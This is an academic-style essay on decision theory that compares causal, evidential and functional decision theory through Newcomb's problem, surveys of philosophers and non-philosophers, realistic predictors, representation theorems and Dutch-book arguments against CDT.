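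A better objection to the comparison with ethics is that most of Railton's examples depend on human weakness. People need a habit of acting quickly in emergencies, for example, because nobody can train himself to hurry only when hurrying is best. A flawless causal reasoner has no such weakness, yet she still has reason to change her procedure if she is going to face a predictor. The demon gives a flawless consequentialist the same kind of reason, but only the predictor sets a fair problem. Self-effacement may therefore count somewhat against R_CDT, though it falls well short of refuting it.

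Defenders of FDT add that praising CDT is self-destructive, because it makes the procedure that CDT itself recommends harder to adopt. The hitchhiker's $48,950 shows how that could happen. But this effect would be a reason to stop praising CDT, and doesn't affect whether R_CDT is true.

Garfinkel grants that self-effacement is some evidence against R_CDT. He gives more weight to a principle he calls "Don't Make Things Worse", that it is not rational to make a decision that will definitely make things worse. R_CDT satisfies this principle, but a criterion that requires the woman in the Bomb case to burn violates it. He thinks no criterion can both satisfy the principle and avoid self-effacement. He admits that intuition is his only reason for giving the principle more weight.

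### Too little time to calculate

Criterion and procedure can also differ when there are no predictors, because calculation takes time. Suppose a woman is choosing among dozens of insurance policies. Her beliefs and preferences determine which has the highest expected utility, but working it out would take a day that she values at $200. If she takes the second-cheapest policy instead, she gets the best one four times in five, and otherwise one that is $300 worse. The shortcut costs her 0.2 × $300 = $60 on average, which is $140 less than calculating.

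If the shortcut picks the wrong policy, one option is to judge the choice of policy by the usual standard and excuse the woman for missing it. Railton's approach fits this option. He recommends standing habits of spending more or less time on a decision depending on how important it seems and how much one knows. Such habits also stop the regress of calculating whether to calculate, because the agent follows them without first working out whether she should.

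The other answer is to change the standard. Weirich (2018), in *Change in the Decision Sciences*, treats normative decision theory as a set of models of rational choice, which become more general as theorists remove their idealisations. The rules he has proposed for agents who fall short of the ideal stay fairly close to the principle of maximising utility. A standard adjusted to the woman's limits could count her choice as rational even when another policy would have had higher expected utility. How she reached the choice would then be part of what makes it rational, so the distinction between criterion and procedure would be less sharp.

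These adjustments don't explain the disagreement over Newcomb's problem, because the arithmetic there takes only a minute. They matter more when we compare P_CDT and P_FDT as everyday methods. *Decision theories as heuristics* recommends discussing heuristics, or practical shortcuts, separately from idealised processes. A heuristic can reproduce the ideal method almost exactly when we understand a situation well, but it seems bound to fall short when the situation includes agents as complicated as ourselves. A heuristic's usefulness also depends on how detailed a description of the situation it requires.

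By that test, P_FDT is demanding, because its user has to work out what her act would cause and also whose choices depend on the same algorithm as hers. A defender can say that this is a problem only for the procedure. But if there is no fact about which graph of logical dependence is correct in some case, R_FDT gives no verdict in that case either.

### Guiding, assessing and explaining

People also use decision theory to explain and predict behaviour. José Luis Bermúdez argued in a 2009 book that no version of the theory can do this and also guide and assess choices. Buchak (2009) finds most of that argument convincing in *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review of the book.

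Part of the difficulty is what utility measures. If it measures only the preferences that an agent's choices reveal, the theory can require her to be consistent but can't restrict her choices in new situations. If it measures how good outcomes really are, we can use it to assess any of her choices, but she can't use it to deliberate, because she knows what is good only through her own beliefs.

Explaining choices and assessing them require different descriptions of outcomes. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how to respond to a disease that threatens 600 people. Most preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But when the same options were described in terms of deaths, most preferred a one-in-three chance that nobody would die to the certain death of 400. We should presumably treat the two descriptions as equivalent when we assess these choices,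 but we have to distinguish them when we explain the choices, because the wording affects what people choose.

Bermúdez also considers a person who would like to go to a bar and not drink, but knows that once there he will want to. A resolute chooser goes and sticks to his decision not to drink. Resoluteness suits an observer assessing his conduct over the whole evening, but it is less useful to him at the bar. If he now prefers to keep to his earlier decision, he is just acting on a present preference, and if he doesn't, it is hard to see what would motivate him to. Bermúdez (2010), in *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, traces this conflict to a clash of perspectives, and the hitchhiker faces the same clash when he reaches town.

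One might respond by using one theory to assess choices and another to make them. Bermúdez thinks this is impossible. In his view, we ought to bring our judgements of probability and value into line with decision theory only because we deliberate with those judgements. So he concludes that a theory that can't guide choices can't be a standard for assessing them. Buchak finds this puzzling, because Bermúdez had earlier argued that we also assess things an agent can't use the theory to deliberate about, such as how she has framed her problem. If so, our assessments must rest on something besides guidance. Buchak is more inclined to think that a theory can be a standard without being useful to the person choosing, which is what believers in R_CDT need.

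In *The End of Decision Theory*, Weatherson thinks the theory describes how a certain kind of idealised decider decides, in order to help explain real behaviour. He denies that its purpose is to help us choose. We shouldn't imitate ideal deciders, because much of what they do makes sense only given how they differ from us. For example, a being that calculated instantly and without effort would compare every insurance policy, but the woman who would lose a day doing so should not. The idealisation is useful when the differences are small enough to ignore.

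On this view, the wealth of one-boxers would not be a reason to adopt FDT, and we would prefer whichever idealisation explained more of what people do. That is a reasonable way to judge a theory meant to explain behaviour, but it offers little help to someone deciding how many boxes to take.

### A standard nobody could follow

Bermúdez's link between guidance and assessment suggests an objection to separating criterion from procedure at all. The objection is that a standard nobody could follow is not a theory of rational choice. Such a standard is easier to accept in ethics, because whether a rescue did the most good may depend on facts nobody knew. But a person who acts sensibly on bad information isn't irrational, so a standard of rationality should depend on what is available to her. This is why causal theorists use her own probabilities and utilities.

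Isaacs and Levinstein argue in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* that we are imperfectly reliable at identifying our own degrees of belief, our utilities and the acts open to us, and so at identifying what any decision theory prescribes. They see this as an opportunity, because it lets a theory base its guidance on facts the agent can't access. If they are right about our limits, requiring that people be able to follow a standard infallibly would rule out every decision theory.

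A more reasonable requirement is that people can follow the standard most of the time. R_CDT easily meets this requirement in Newcomb's problem, since anyone can take both boxes. Garfinkel's lifetime criterion is much harder to follow, because an agent would have to compare every procedure she might have used over her whole life, in every situation she might have met. Its defenders can reply, as Bales did for utilitarians, that a standard may be correct even if it is hopeless as a method. But then they can't reject R_CDT merely because P_CDT is a poor method.

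## How much do intuitions about imagined cases prove?

Many arguments about decision theory reach a point where someone describes a case and expects the reader to see which choice is rational. The Bomb case, for example, counts against FDT only if readers find burning to death to save $100 as absurd as MacAskill does. Garfinkel also relies only on intuition when he ranks "Don't Make Things Worse" above avoiding self-effacement.

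### Counterexample and repair

A critic typically describes a case in which a theory recommends a choice that seems plainly irrational. A defender can then revise the theory, argue that it doesn't recommend that choice, or decide that the choice is rational. The goal of this process is what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, a state in which someone's general principles and her judgements about cases fit together because she has adjusted each in light of the other. She may give up a judgement to save a principle that explains many of her other judgements, so no single case has to be decisive.

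Much of CDT's support comes from this method. Egan (2005), in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, says that he and many other philosophers became causal theorists because EDT endorses irrational choices in a range of examples, such as the smoking lesion. *Problems for Decision Theories* (2008) gives a more everyday example, in which someone who wants to watch television believes that watching it is correlated with idiocy but doesn't cause it. If he hates the thought of being an idiot enough, EDT tells him not to watch, even though this won't affect whether he is one. Critics call this "managing the news".

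Egan then used the method to argue against CDT. In his Psychopath Button case, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but he would much rather live alongside them than die. He doubts that he is a psychopath, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

Suppose Paul values living in a world without psychopaths at 10, dying at −100, and leaving the button alone at 0. He thinks there is a 5% chance that he is a psychopath, and a 95% chance given that he presses. Pressing doesn't turn anyone into a psychopath, so CDT uses the first figure, values pressing at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and recommends it. EDT uses the second, values pressing at 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 100 = −94.5, and recommends leaving the button alone. Egan asks readers to set their theories aside and imagine being Paul, and he expects them to find pressing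 irrational.

Paul can't keep believing the 5% figure if he decides to press. Once he expects to press, he should think he is probably a psychopath, and CDT then recommends not pressing. With these numbers, it recommends against pressing whenever he thinks the chance is more than 1/11, or about 9%. If he then becomes sure that he won't press, the chance looks small again and CDT recommends pressing. Schwarz thinks the case matters because it involves an easily overlooked connection between rational choice and rational credence. Some causal theorists deny that the case is a counterexample to CDT. They say that CDT recommends pressing given the beliefs Paul starts with, whereas Egan condemns pressing given the beliefs Paul would have once he decided to press.

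According to *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019), which defends CDT, many philosophers thought CDT more successful than EDT until cases like this led various philosophers to modify or reject it. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, accepts Egan's verdicts and proposes a new theory that stays as close to CDT as possible. *Egan and Agents* instead revises EDT by adding a test for when its conditional probabilities would mislead the agent. Solomon, in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, keeps CDT and explains the intuitions away. On this account, someone who takes the envelope in the Frustrater case is showing ordinary risk aversion, which was a problem for expected utility theory before CDT existed. Risk aversion might also explain some of the reluctance to press Egan's button.

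Ahmed (2010) argues in *Smokers and psychos* that if the familiar Newcomb-like cases don't refute CDT, Egan's don't either. A convinced two-boxer can conclude that Egan's cases don't refute CDT. But someone who is certain that Paul shouldn't press the button can accept the same conditional and conclude that the familiar cases refute CDT too. Ahmed's conditional rules out using only Egan's cases against CDT, but people must still decide which verdict to give up by asking how sure they are of each.

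### What people say about Newcomb's problem

Neal knows of nobody who denies that the agent in the usual smoking lesion problem should smoke, but philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem. In a 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 292 of 931 respondents (31.4%) accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, 198 (21.3%) accepted or leaned towards taking one, and 441 (47.4%) gave some other response.

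*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports on a second survey, from 2020, which put 100 questions to around 2,000 philosophers. Of the 1,071 who answered the question about Newcomb's problem, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one (*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*). These figures leave out people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough, so they aren't directly comparable with the raw 2009 figures. In departments like those in the first survey, the split was 43% to 28%, so about 60% of those who chose a side favoured two boxes, as in 2009. Among 48 specialists in decision theory, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one.

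Most groups outside philosophy favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* summarises a collection of polls by Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, and suggests that non-philosophers favour one box about as strongly as philosophers favour two.

In 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky asked 40 people to choose between taking only box B and taking both box A and box B. The participants had just answered dozens of questions about prisoner's dilemmas, and the psychologists told them that a program developed at MIT had analysed those answers and predicted their choice. Box A held 20 points. Box B held 250 points if the program had predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Participants were also told that 92% of people who took only box B had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of those who took both boxes.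 At those rates, taking only box B was worth an average of 0.92 × 250 = 230 points, and taking both was worth 20 + 0.17 × 250 = 62.5. Of the 40 people, 65% took only box B and 35% took both.

Shafir and Tversky saw no good reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, some people defected when they knew the other player's choice, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it. Shafir and Tversky called this "quasi-magical thinking", meaning that people act as if their choice could influence something even though they don't believe it can.

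Neal doubts that this was a true Newcomb problem. The program didn't exist, the prize was worth about a dollar, and people had little time to think. They also may not have thought the program's record applied to them in particular. His objections make the 65% a poor guide to what people would do after careful thought about a million dollars, but they don't show that a better experiment would have found more two-boxers.

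*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two online studies with opposite results. In both, people imagine a game show that offers them $1,000. A machine that has never been wrong has already put $1,000,000 into their bank account if it predicted they would refuse. In the first study, 84 of 99 people refused, which amounts to one-boxing. In the second, 61 of 92 took the money.

The researchers had changed only three things. They added a sentence to explain that the machine collected its information before the show. They asked participants four comprehension questions instead of two, intending the new ones to cover what participants would get if the machine were wrong. They also recruited participants through a different website.

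| Group (number of people) | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American* readers, 1974 (652) | 74% | 26% |
| Controlled experiment, 1979 (19) | 89% | 11% |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 (40) | 65% | 35% |
| Philosophers, 2009 (931) | 21% | 31% |
| Philosophers, 2020 (1,071) | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 (48) | 21% | 73% |
| First game-show study (99) | 85% | 15% |
| Second game-show study (92) | 34% | 66% |

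*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* attributes the reversal mainly to the extra questions. It suggests that people tend to treat a very strong correlation as causal, and that thinking about a wrong prediction reminds them that the money is either there or not. That is plausible, but the questions may also have made people worry about an outcome the story presents as almost impossible. Each study excluded about 71% of its participants, mostly for failing checks on attention or comprehension, so we can't learn much about the general public from either.

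### What a divided verdict is worth

Among philosophers who took a side on Newcomb's problem in a 2020 survey, about 56% favoured taking both boxes and 44% favoured taking one. Whichever answer is right, at most 56% of them have it, so their judgement is at best slightly more reliable than a coin toss. A majority of that size could still be good evidence if a thousand people had judged independently, but philosophers read many of the same papers and often have the same teachers.

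The specialists are less divided, and they may see something that others miss. In 2009, philosophy undergraduates who took a side split almost evenly, 40 for one box and 35 for two. This would fit the idea that further study makes the case for two-boxing clearer, but also the idea that people who find causal arguments convincing are more likely to specialise in decision theory. In either case, a specialist's answer probably reflects the theory she has come to accept, so counting it as an intuition in favour of that theory double-counts the arguments that persuaded her.

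We also can't easily tell which theory an ordinary person's choice supports. Dilip Ninan argues that anyone facing Newcomb's problem should have some slight credence that her choice affects the contents of the box. With the usual payoffs, CDT recommends one-boxing if that credence is above 0.1%, because the chance of causing a $1,000,000 gain then outweighs the loss of $1,000. So a person who one-boxes may be following CDT but doubting the stipulation that her choice can't affect what is in the box.

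Two-boxers are no easier to interpret. Causal theorists such as Joyce say that a two-boxer should still prefer to learn that she had taken one box, since that would be evidence that she had won more money. But in the second game-show study, 56 of the 61 two-boxers said that if they woke up unable to remember their choice, they would prefer to learn that they had taken the $1,000. They chose as CDT recommends, but apparently not for the reasons causal theorists give.

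### Imagined predictors and ordinary habits

Some philosophers think Newcomb's problem is too strange for our reactions to it to matter. Ahmed has called it a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that no conceivable situation meets all the conditions the story seems to set. In daily life, when people who do one thing nearly always end up rich and people who do another nearly always end up poor, what they do usually helps cause the difference. Someone who has learned to expect this may keep expecting it in a story that explicitly rules it out.

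Vivid details can also influence the verdict. In the dialogue *Newcomb University*, a causal theorist called Causey sticks fingers into devices that look like electrical outlets, and is surprised to learn that some were ordinary outlets. The scene makes CDT seem wrong, just as the bomb case makes FDT seem wrong. The harm from following a theory is much easier to imagine when it is pain than when it is a missing $1,000.

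People who distrust such reactions and prefer to start from general principles still accept those principles because they seem right. Shafir and Tversky appealed to the sure-thing principle, under which someone who would prefer one option to another whatever the state of the world should also prefer it when she doesn't know the state. They concluded that people's choices were irrational, but a defender of those choices could treat them as evidence against the principle. The driver who pays to protect her windshield shows that the principle needs a restriction, and most people notice this only when they think about a case like hers. General principles may depend less on the wording of a story, but it is harder to see everything they imply.

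### A predictor one could actually build

Neal's remedy is instead to keep using cases but make them concrete. He thinks the debate has lasted so long because philosophers haven't asked how the predictor works. She doesn't need superhuman powers, since EDT and CDT disagree even when her predictions are only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

In Neal's version, the predictor sorts people into categories. She might ask whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain larger than 1,300 cm³, which gives 16 categories. She then recruits a sample of people, uses fake evidence to convince them that they face a predictor of a certain accuracy, and records how many in each category take one box. If these data wouldn't let her predict as accurately as she claimed, she repeats the experiment with a lower claim until the claimed accuracy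 matches what she can achieve. Neal admits that she would need plenty of money and few scruples.

In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% to a category in which 55% do. If she predicts the majority choice in each category, she correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To equalize these rates, she predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and a random 13.9% of the larger one. She then correctly predicts 77% of each group. By EDT's calculation, taking one box is worth $770,000 and taking both is worth $231,000.

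The player must also be able to apply this 77% to herself, which the philosophy graduate student in the earlier story could not do. If she doesn't know her category, it applies to her. Neal shows that it can also apply if she knows her category but has no idea how its members tend to choose, provided that nothing else distinguishes the categories. The most serious difficulty is that people know a lot about themselves, and someone who thinks of an unusual argument for two-boxing may doubt that the predictor foresaw it. Neal concludes that we can at least easily imagine a realistic Newcomb problem. This largely answers Bermúdez, who had challenged defenders of the problem to describe one.

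### From the lesion to a whole city

Neal tries to persuade one-boxers, in stages, to take both boxes in this realistic case. He begins with a version of the smoking lesion problem in which the lesion affects which decision rule people use. Everyone wants to smoke, but people with the lesion are more likely to get cancer and more likely to follow a rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. The tickle defence no longer helps, because everyone has the desire to smoke, so having it is not evidence of the lesion. Neal still thinks smoking is rational, since the causal story is as clear as before. He suspects that people relied on that story all along, and that evidential theorists added the tickle defence afterwards.

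His next stage is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. Suppose that the players are adults in Toronto, and each knows that either 80% or 20% of them would take one box. The predictor has found out which. If one-boxers are the majority, she puts $1,000,000 in every player's opaque box, and otherwise she leaves all of them empty. A player who considers herself typical, and who begins with even odds, should treat her own choice as evidence about the majority. If she takes one box, the probability that it is full is

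0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, because the expected payoff is $800,000, compared with $201,000 for taking both boxes. But every player in Toronto has the same amount in the opaque box, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. Neal concludes that the "why ain'cha rich?" argument fails here.

That is true within one city. If we imagine many cities, half with 80% one-boxers and half with 20%, one-boxers average $800,000 across all of them and two-boxers $201,000. The same reversal appeared in the baseball bets and Wells's game, and the same dispute remains over which average to use. The Toronto case shows much more clearly why choice and contents are correlated. A player can see that she is one of a crowd whose members resemble one another, and it seems odd for her to leave $1,000 behind to be evidence about the others.

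Neal extends this picture to a predictor who relies on categories of people. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their religion, diet, reading and perhaps their approach to Newcomb's problem. The predictor is 80% accurate, but the player doesn't know whether the forecast is based on church records, library loans or bowling scores. Neal argues that if the player knew exactly how her choice and the forecast were connected, she should clearly take both boxes. Since this holds for every possible connection, she should also take both when she doesn't know which connection exists.

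This last step applies the sure-thing principle, which evidential theorists have already rejected in cases like this. John Pollock had made a similar argument about a predictor who relies on a gene. He argued that a player who knew which variant she had should take both boxes, so she should also take both if she doesn't know. Ahmed replied that she faces a different problem before she finds out, because her choice is still evidence about the contents, and that treating this difference as irrelevant begs the question against EDT. Neal expects some people to take one box even in Toronto, and explains this as quasi-magical thinking. But that explanation is needed only if taking one box there is a mistake, so it can't be a reason to think it is one.

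### A predictor who copies the player

Neal's exception for a nearly perfect predictor rests on his argument that, to be right 99.99% of the time, she would have to simulate each player's thoughts in detail, along with the surroundings, since a choice might depend on a stray memory or a broken pencil. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, and he doubts that a good enough one will ever be practical. If someone did make one, he thinks the simulated player would be conscious, because he holds that a mind depends only on how its parts function. A player who knew the method therefore couldn't tell whether she was the original or the simulation.

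Taking one box costs $1,000 if she is the original. If she is the simulation, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the original's box. At even odds, one-boxing is better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500,

so CDT recommends it. In fact, CDT would recommend it to anyone who thought there was more than about a 0.1% chance that she was the simulation. Neal adds that if the predictor ran several unreliable simulations, a player might do best to choose at random.

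The calculation assumes that the simulated player cares about the original. If she were selfish, CDT would recommend taking both boxes, because she would gain by doing so if she were the original. Neal thinks such selfishness would be bizarre in someone who is never sure whether she is the original or the simulation. He also accepts that the simulation arguably breaks the rules of Newcomb's problem, because a player is supposed to know that the predictor has already filled the boxes. If so, a nearly perfect version of the problem is impossible.

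### Does detail settle the question?

Neal has replaced one puzzle with two, and CDT gives a plausible answer to each. This may explain why many people are drawn to taking one box when the predictor seems infallible, but less so when they understand that she is only using statistics. The disagreement remains, because EDT still recommends taking one box in the Toronto case, and someone who accepts that recommendation isn't mistaken about how the predictor works. But a poll on the Toronto case would be more informative than another poll on the original, since fewer of the one-boxers would be imagining that their choice affects the money in the boxes.

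The added detail also makes these cases less useful for testing FDT. In the simulation case, FDT recommends one box, as CDT does. In Toronto, its recommendation depends on how many of the people sampled by the predictor used the same algorithm as the player. If very few did, changing the algorithm's output wouldn't change the forecast, and FDT also recommends two boxes. If enough did that changing the output would change the majority choice, FDT recommends one. Neal doesn't specify how many did, so intuitions about Toronto can't count for or against FDT until someone does.

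## Can formal conditions decide between the theories?

People disagree about particular cases, so some theorists start from general conditions instead. They list what any acceptable theory must do and check which theories do it. If only one of CDT and EDT met every condition on an agreed list, the polls about Newcomb's problem wouldn't matter much.

| Condition | What it requires | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
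| Dominance | Prefer an act that is better in every state | yes, for states the acts don't causally affect | yes, for states the acts are no evidence about |
| A verdict in every problem | Permit at least one act | yes, but the verdict can change as the agent makes up her mind | yes, unless she is already certain that she won't perform some act |
| Independence from partitions | Rank acts the same way however one divides up the states | only among states beyond her control, in the usual version | yes |
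| Consistency over time | Permit carrying out a plan exactly when it would have been rational to choose it in advance | no | no |
| Immunity to sure loss | Never accept a certain loss when one could have lost nothing | no | no, at least if someone can erase her memory |

The example of the extortionist and the windshield showed that dominance needs some restriction, and each theory satisfies dominance under its own restriction. Only causal decision theory's version applies to the contents of Newcomb's opaque box, so a critic who cites dominance against EDT must first defend that version.

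Simple rules can violate independence from partitions. *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) considers an agent who has no probabilities and treats every state as equally likely. One option pays 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, and the other pays 1 and 7. The averages are 5 and 4, so she prefers the first option. Splitting the second state into two duplicates changes the averages to 4 and 5, which reverses her preference. Expected utility avoids this because splitting a state also divides its probability between the duplicates.

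CDT has a subtler difficulty. Suppose we describe Newcomb's problem by whether the forecast is correct:

| | Forecast correct | Forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The forecast is correct with probability 0.99 whichever choice the agent makes. If she divides the possibilities into "forecast correct" and "forecast incorrect" and uses that probability for both choices, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as under EDT. A causal theorist must therefore exclude this partition. Wedgwood explains that EDT allows any partition, while CDT allows only states that the agent is rationally certain are beyond her control. These states don't qualify, because her choice determines whether an existing forecast turns out correct. James Joyce found a formulation of CDT that gives the same values under every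 partition, but it always evaluates acts by what they would cause, so it gives evidential theorists no new reason to accept CDT.

### Choices that undermine themselves

CDT always ranks the available acts, but in Death in Damascus its ranking changes with the traveller's beliefs about what he will do. Death waits in Damascus or Aleppo, whichever he predicted the traveller would choose. Let survival be worth 100 and death 0, and let Death be right 99% of the time. If the traveller thinks he is 90% likely to stay in Damascus, the chance that Death is there is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892, so CDT values Aleppo at 89.2 and Damascus at 10.8. If he comes to think he is 90% likely to go to Aleppo, these values swap. EDT values each city at 1 and is indifferent.

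Richard Jeffrey proposed that a rational choice should be ratifiable, meaning that no alternative looks better on the assumption that one has made it. Neither city is ratifiable, so a theory that permits only ratifiable choices gives no verdict here, nor does it give one in Egan's Psychopath Button case. Wedgwood counts the button case against the requirement because he thinks the rational choice for Paul is to leave the button alone.

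Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, proves that an agent can face a similar difficulty however she decides. She must pick one of *n* boxes, and she gives each choice a probability above zero. She is sure that a predictor knows these probabilities and has put a prize in the first box whose probability is at most 1/*n*. Such a box must exist because the probabilities sum to 1. She can work out which box it is, yet she gives herself a probability of at least 1 − 1/*n* of taking a different one. With four boxes at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the prize is in the third, and her probability of missing it is 80%. If she gave the third box a probability above 25%, the predictor would have put the prize elsewhere.

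Hoang ranks choices by conditional expectation, as EDT does, but CDT gives the same ranking because the agent knows where the prize is. So the theorem limits how sure an agent can be of following either theory. The payoff also depends on what the agent *believes* she will do, not only on what she does or would do, so the problem isn't fair by the usual definitions. The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, because his framework doesn't allow such payoffs. Hoang concludes that an algorithm can choose the best act in many problems but not in all.

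### What representation theorems show

A representation theorem shows that if someone's preferences obey certain axioms, we can find probabilities and utilities such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Many people accept expected utility because of these theorems, so one might hope that the theorems also settle which kind of expected utility to use.

In Leonard Savage's theorem (1954), an act assigns an outcome to every state, and the theorem yields one probability for each state, whatever the act. This resembles CDT, but Savage's axioms, which include a version of the sure-thing principle, don't specify what the states are. Someone who divides Newcomb's problem into the states "forecast correct" and "forecast wrong" can therefore obey all the axioms and take one box.

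Jeffrey treated acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, and preferences as attitudes to learning that a proposition is true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms. One of them requires that if two propositions can't both be true, the proposition that one or the other is true ranks somewhere between them. If an agent's preferences obey the axioms, we can represent her as ranking acts by conditional expected value, as EDT does. Usually, more than one probability function fits the same preferences.

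Joyce (1999) proved a theorem about preferences under a supposition, and the theorem covers more than one way of supposing. The result is EDT if the agent supposes an act as she would on learning that she had performed it, and CDT if she supposes it as she would when imagining what it would bring about.

Followers of each theory are therefore coherent by their own axioms. To get from Savage's theorem to two-boxing, a causal theorist must add that the states must be causally independent of the act. An evidential theorist who argues from Jeffrey and Bolker must add that an act's value as news is what matters in a choice. The two sides were already arguing about these added assumptions before anyone proved a theorem.

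### Selling boxes to a causal theorist

A Dutch book is a set of deals that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them. Dutch books have long been used to argue for expected utility, and *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses the method to argue against CDT.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and he can't randomise. Any box he buys contains the money with probability 0.25, so he can expect

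0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

EDT recommends walking away. Under CDT, the buyer uses his present beliefs about the boxes. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would take box 1, box 2 or neither. Box 1 is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and box 2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These probabilities sum to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one box has a probability of ½ or more of being full. Buying that box has an expected value of at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so CDT recommends buying a box, even though the buyer will agree with the seller, once he has paid, that his box is probably empty.

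Oesterheld and Conitzer grant that no theory can get the highest payoff in every problem, as cases like Skalse's show. They object that the buyer loses voluntarily. The usual reply to "why ain'cha rich?" is also weaker here than in Newcomb's problem, since everyone can leave with what he brought. A causal theorist can say that the buyer merely picked the wrong box, because the other one probably holds $3, but the buyer can foresee that he will say this whichever box he picks.

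The seller doesn't need to be very accurate, which matters because causal theorists might deny that anyone could predict them well. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. CDT still values one of them at $1.05 or more, but a purchased box is worth only 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.945 on average, so a buyer who pays $1 loses 5.5 cents on average. Tossing a coin doesn't protect every causal buyer either. CDT never strictly favours tossing one in the original game, so a buyer who breaks ties in some predictable way still follows CDT and still loses. If the seller can see him toss a coin, she can punish him by emptying the boxes, and CDT then recommends choosing without one.

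They might instead say that such cases are irrelevant, just as a car's performance underwater is irrelevant to whether it is a good car. Oesterheld and Conitzer think few decision theorists will want to say this, because the case is so similar to the one that is supposed to show CDT's merits.

A second version makes the expected loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and can't bind himself to do otherwise. On Monday he treats Tuesday's choice like any other uncertain event and expects it to cost him $0.25. He therefore pays the $0.20, although he could have declined both offers and lost nothing. He would also pay if he followed EDT on Monday but knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday, so the loss results from how he would choose on Tuesday.

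Causal decision theorists' best reply is that agents often have good reason to choose differently from how they planned, as CDT agents do in Newcomb's problem and EDT agents do in the transparent version. In Wells's game, a player who follows EDT will even pay $2,000 to avoid seeing a light that the player could have ignored.

Oesterheld and Conitzer accept the comparison but point out that in those cases, something happens between the two choices that takes away the agent's influence over the boxes or gives her evidence about them. Nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday. Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, similarly diagnoses cases in which CDT guarantees a loss, blaming the idea that an agent may disregard evidence about her own act that any observer would use. This distinction makes CDT's loss harder to excuse than EDT's in Wells's game, but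 EDT is not immune to Dutch books. Conitzer had earlier published one against evidential theorists in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where someone wakes up without knowing whether she has woken before.

### Repairs to CDT

A causal theorist could follow on Tuesday the policy she would have committed herself to on Monday. This avoids the $0.20 fee but still loses money in the one-day version, which has no earlier choice. Oddly, it also makes her choice in Newcomb's problem depend on whether she had an unrelated decision to make earlier. Suppose a predictor examines her on Friday and she faces the boxes on Saturday. If she had to decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, she takes one box, because that is the policy she would have chosen on Thursday. Without the peppermint decision, her first choice comes after the examination, and she takes both boxes.

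Another repair uses imprecise probabilities. The buyer might consider two views, one on which box 1 is empty with probability 0.75 and one on which box 2 is. If he judges each act by the less favourable view, buying either box has an expected value of −$0.25, so he declines. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because doing so pays $1,000 more on every view, so this repair preserves causal dominance. However, he must sometimes refuse two opposite bets even though, on any single view, at least one of them is worth taking. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard their case as a devastating counterexample to CDT in its orthodox form, but they do not rule out a version like this.

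### Newcomb Insurance

Two-boxers often appeal to the principle that people shouldn't choose an act if they know that a specific alternative would have made them better off. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ahmed argues in his 2014 book that anyone who accepts this principle for single choices must also accept it for sequences of choices, and that applying it to sequences causes problems for CDT.

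Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* examines at length an example called Newcomb Insurance. An agent can take only an opaque box (one-boxing) or also take a transparent box, which is empty. The opaque box holds $100 if a highly reliable predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing what is inside, the agent must bet on the forecast. She can bet that it was correct, which wins $25 or loses $75, or that it was wrong, which wins $75 or loses $25.

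| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "correct" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "correct" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

When the time comes to bet, she is nearly sure that the forecast was correct, so CDT recommends betting "correct". She can foresee this while choosing boxes, so CDT recommends taking one box if she thinks the predictor forecast one, and both if she thinks he forecast both. But whatever the forecast was, she would get $50 more by making the other choice of boxes and betting "wrong".

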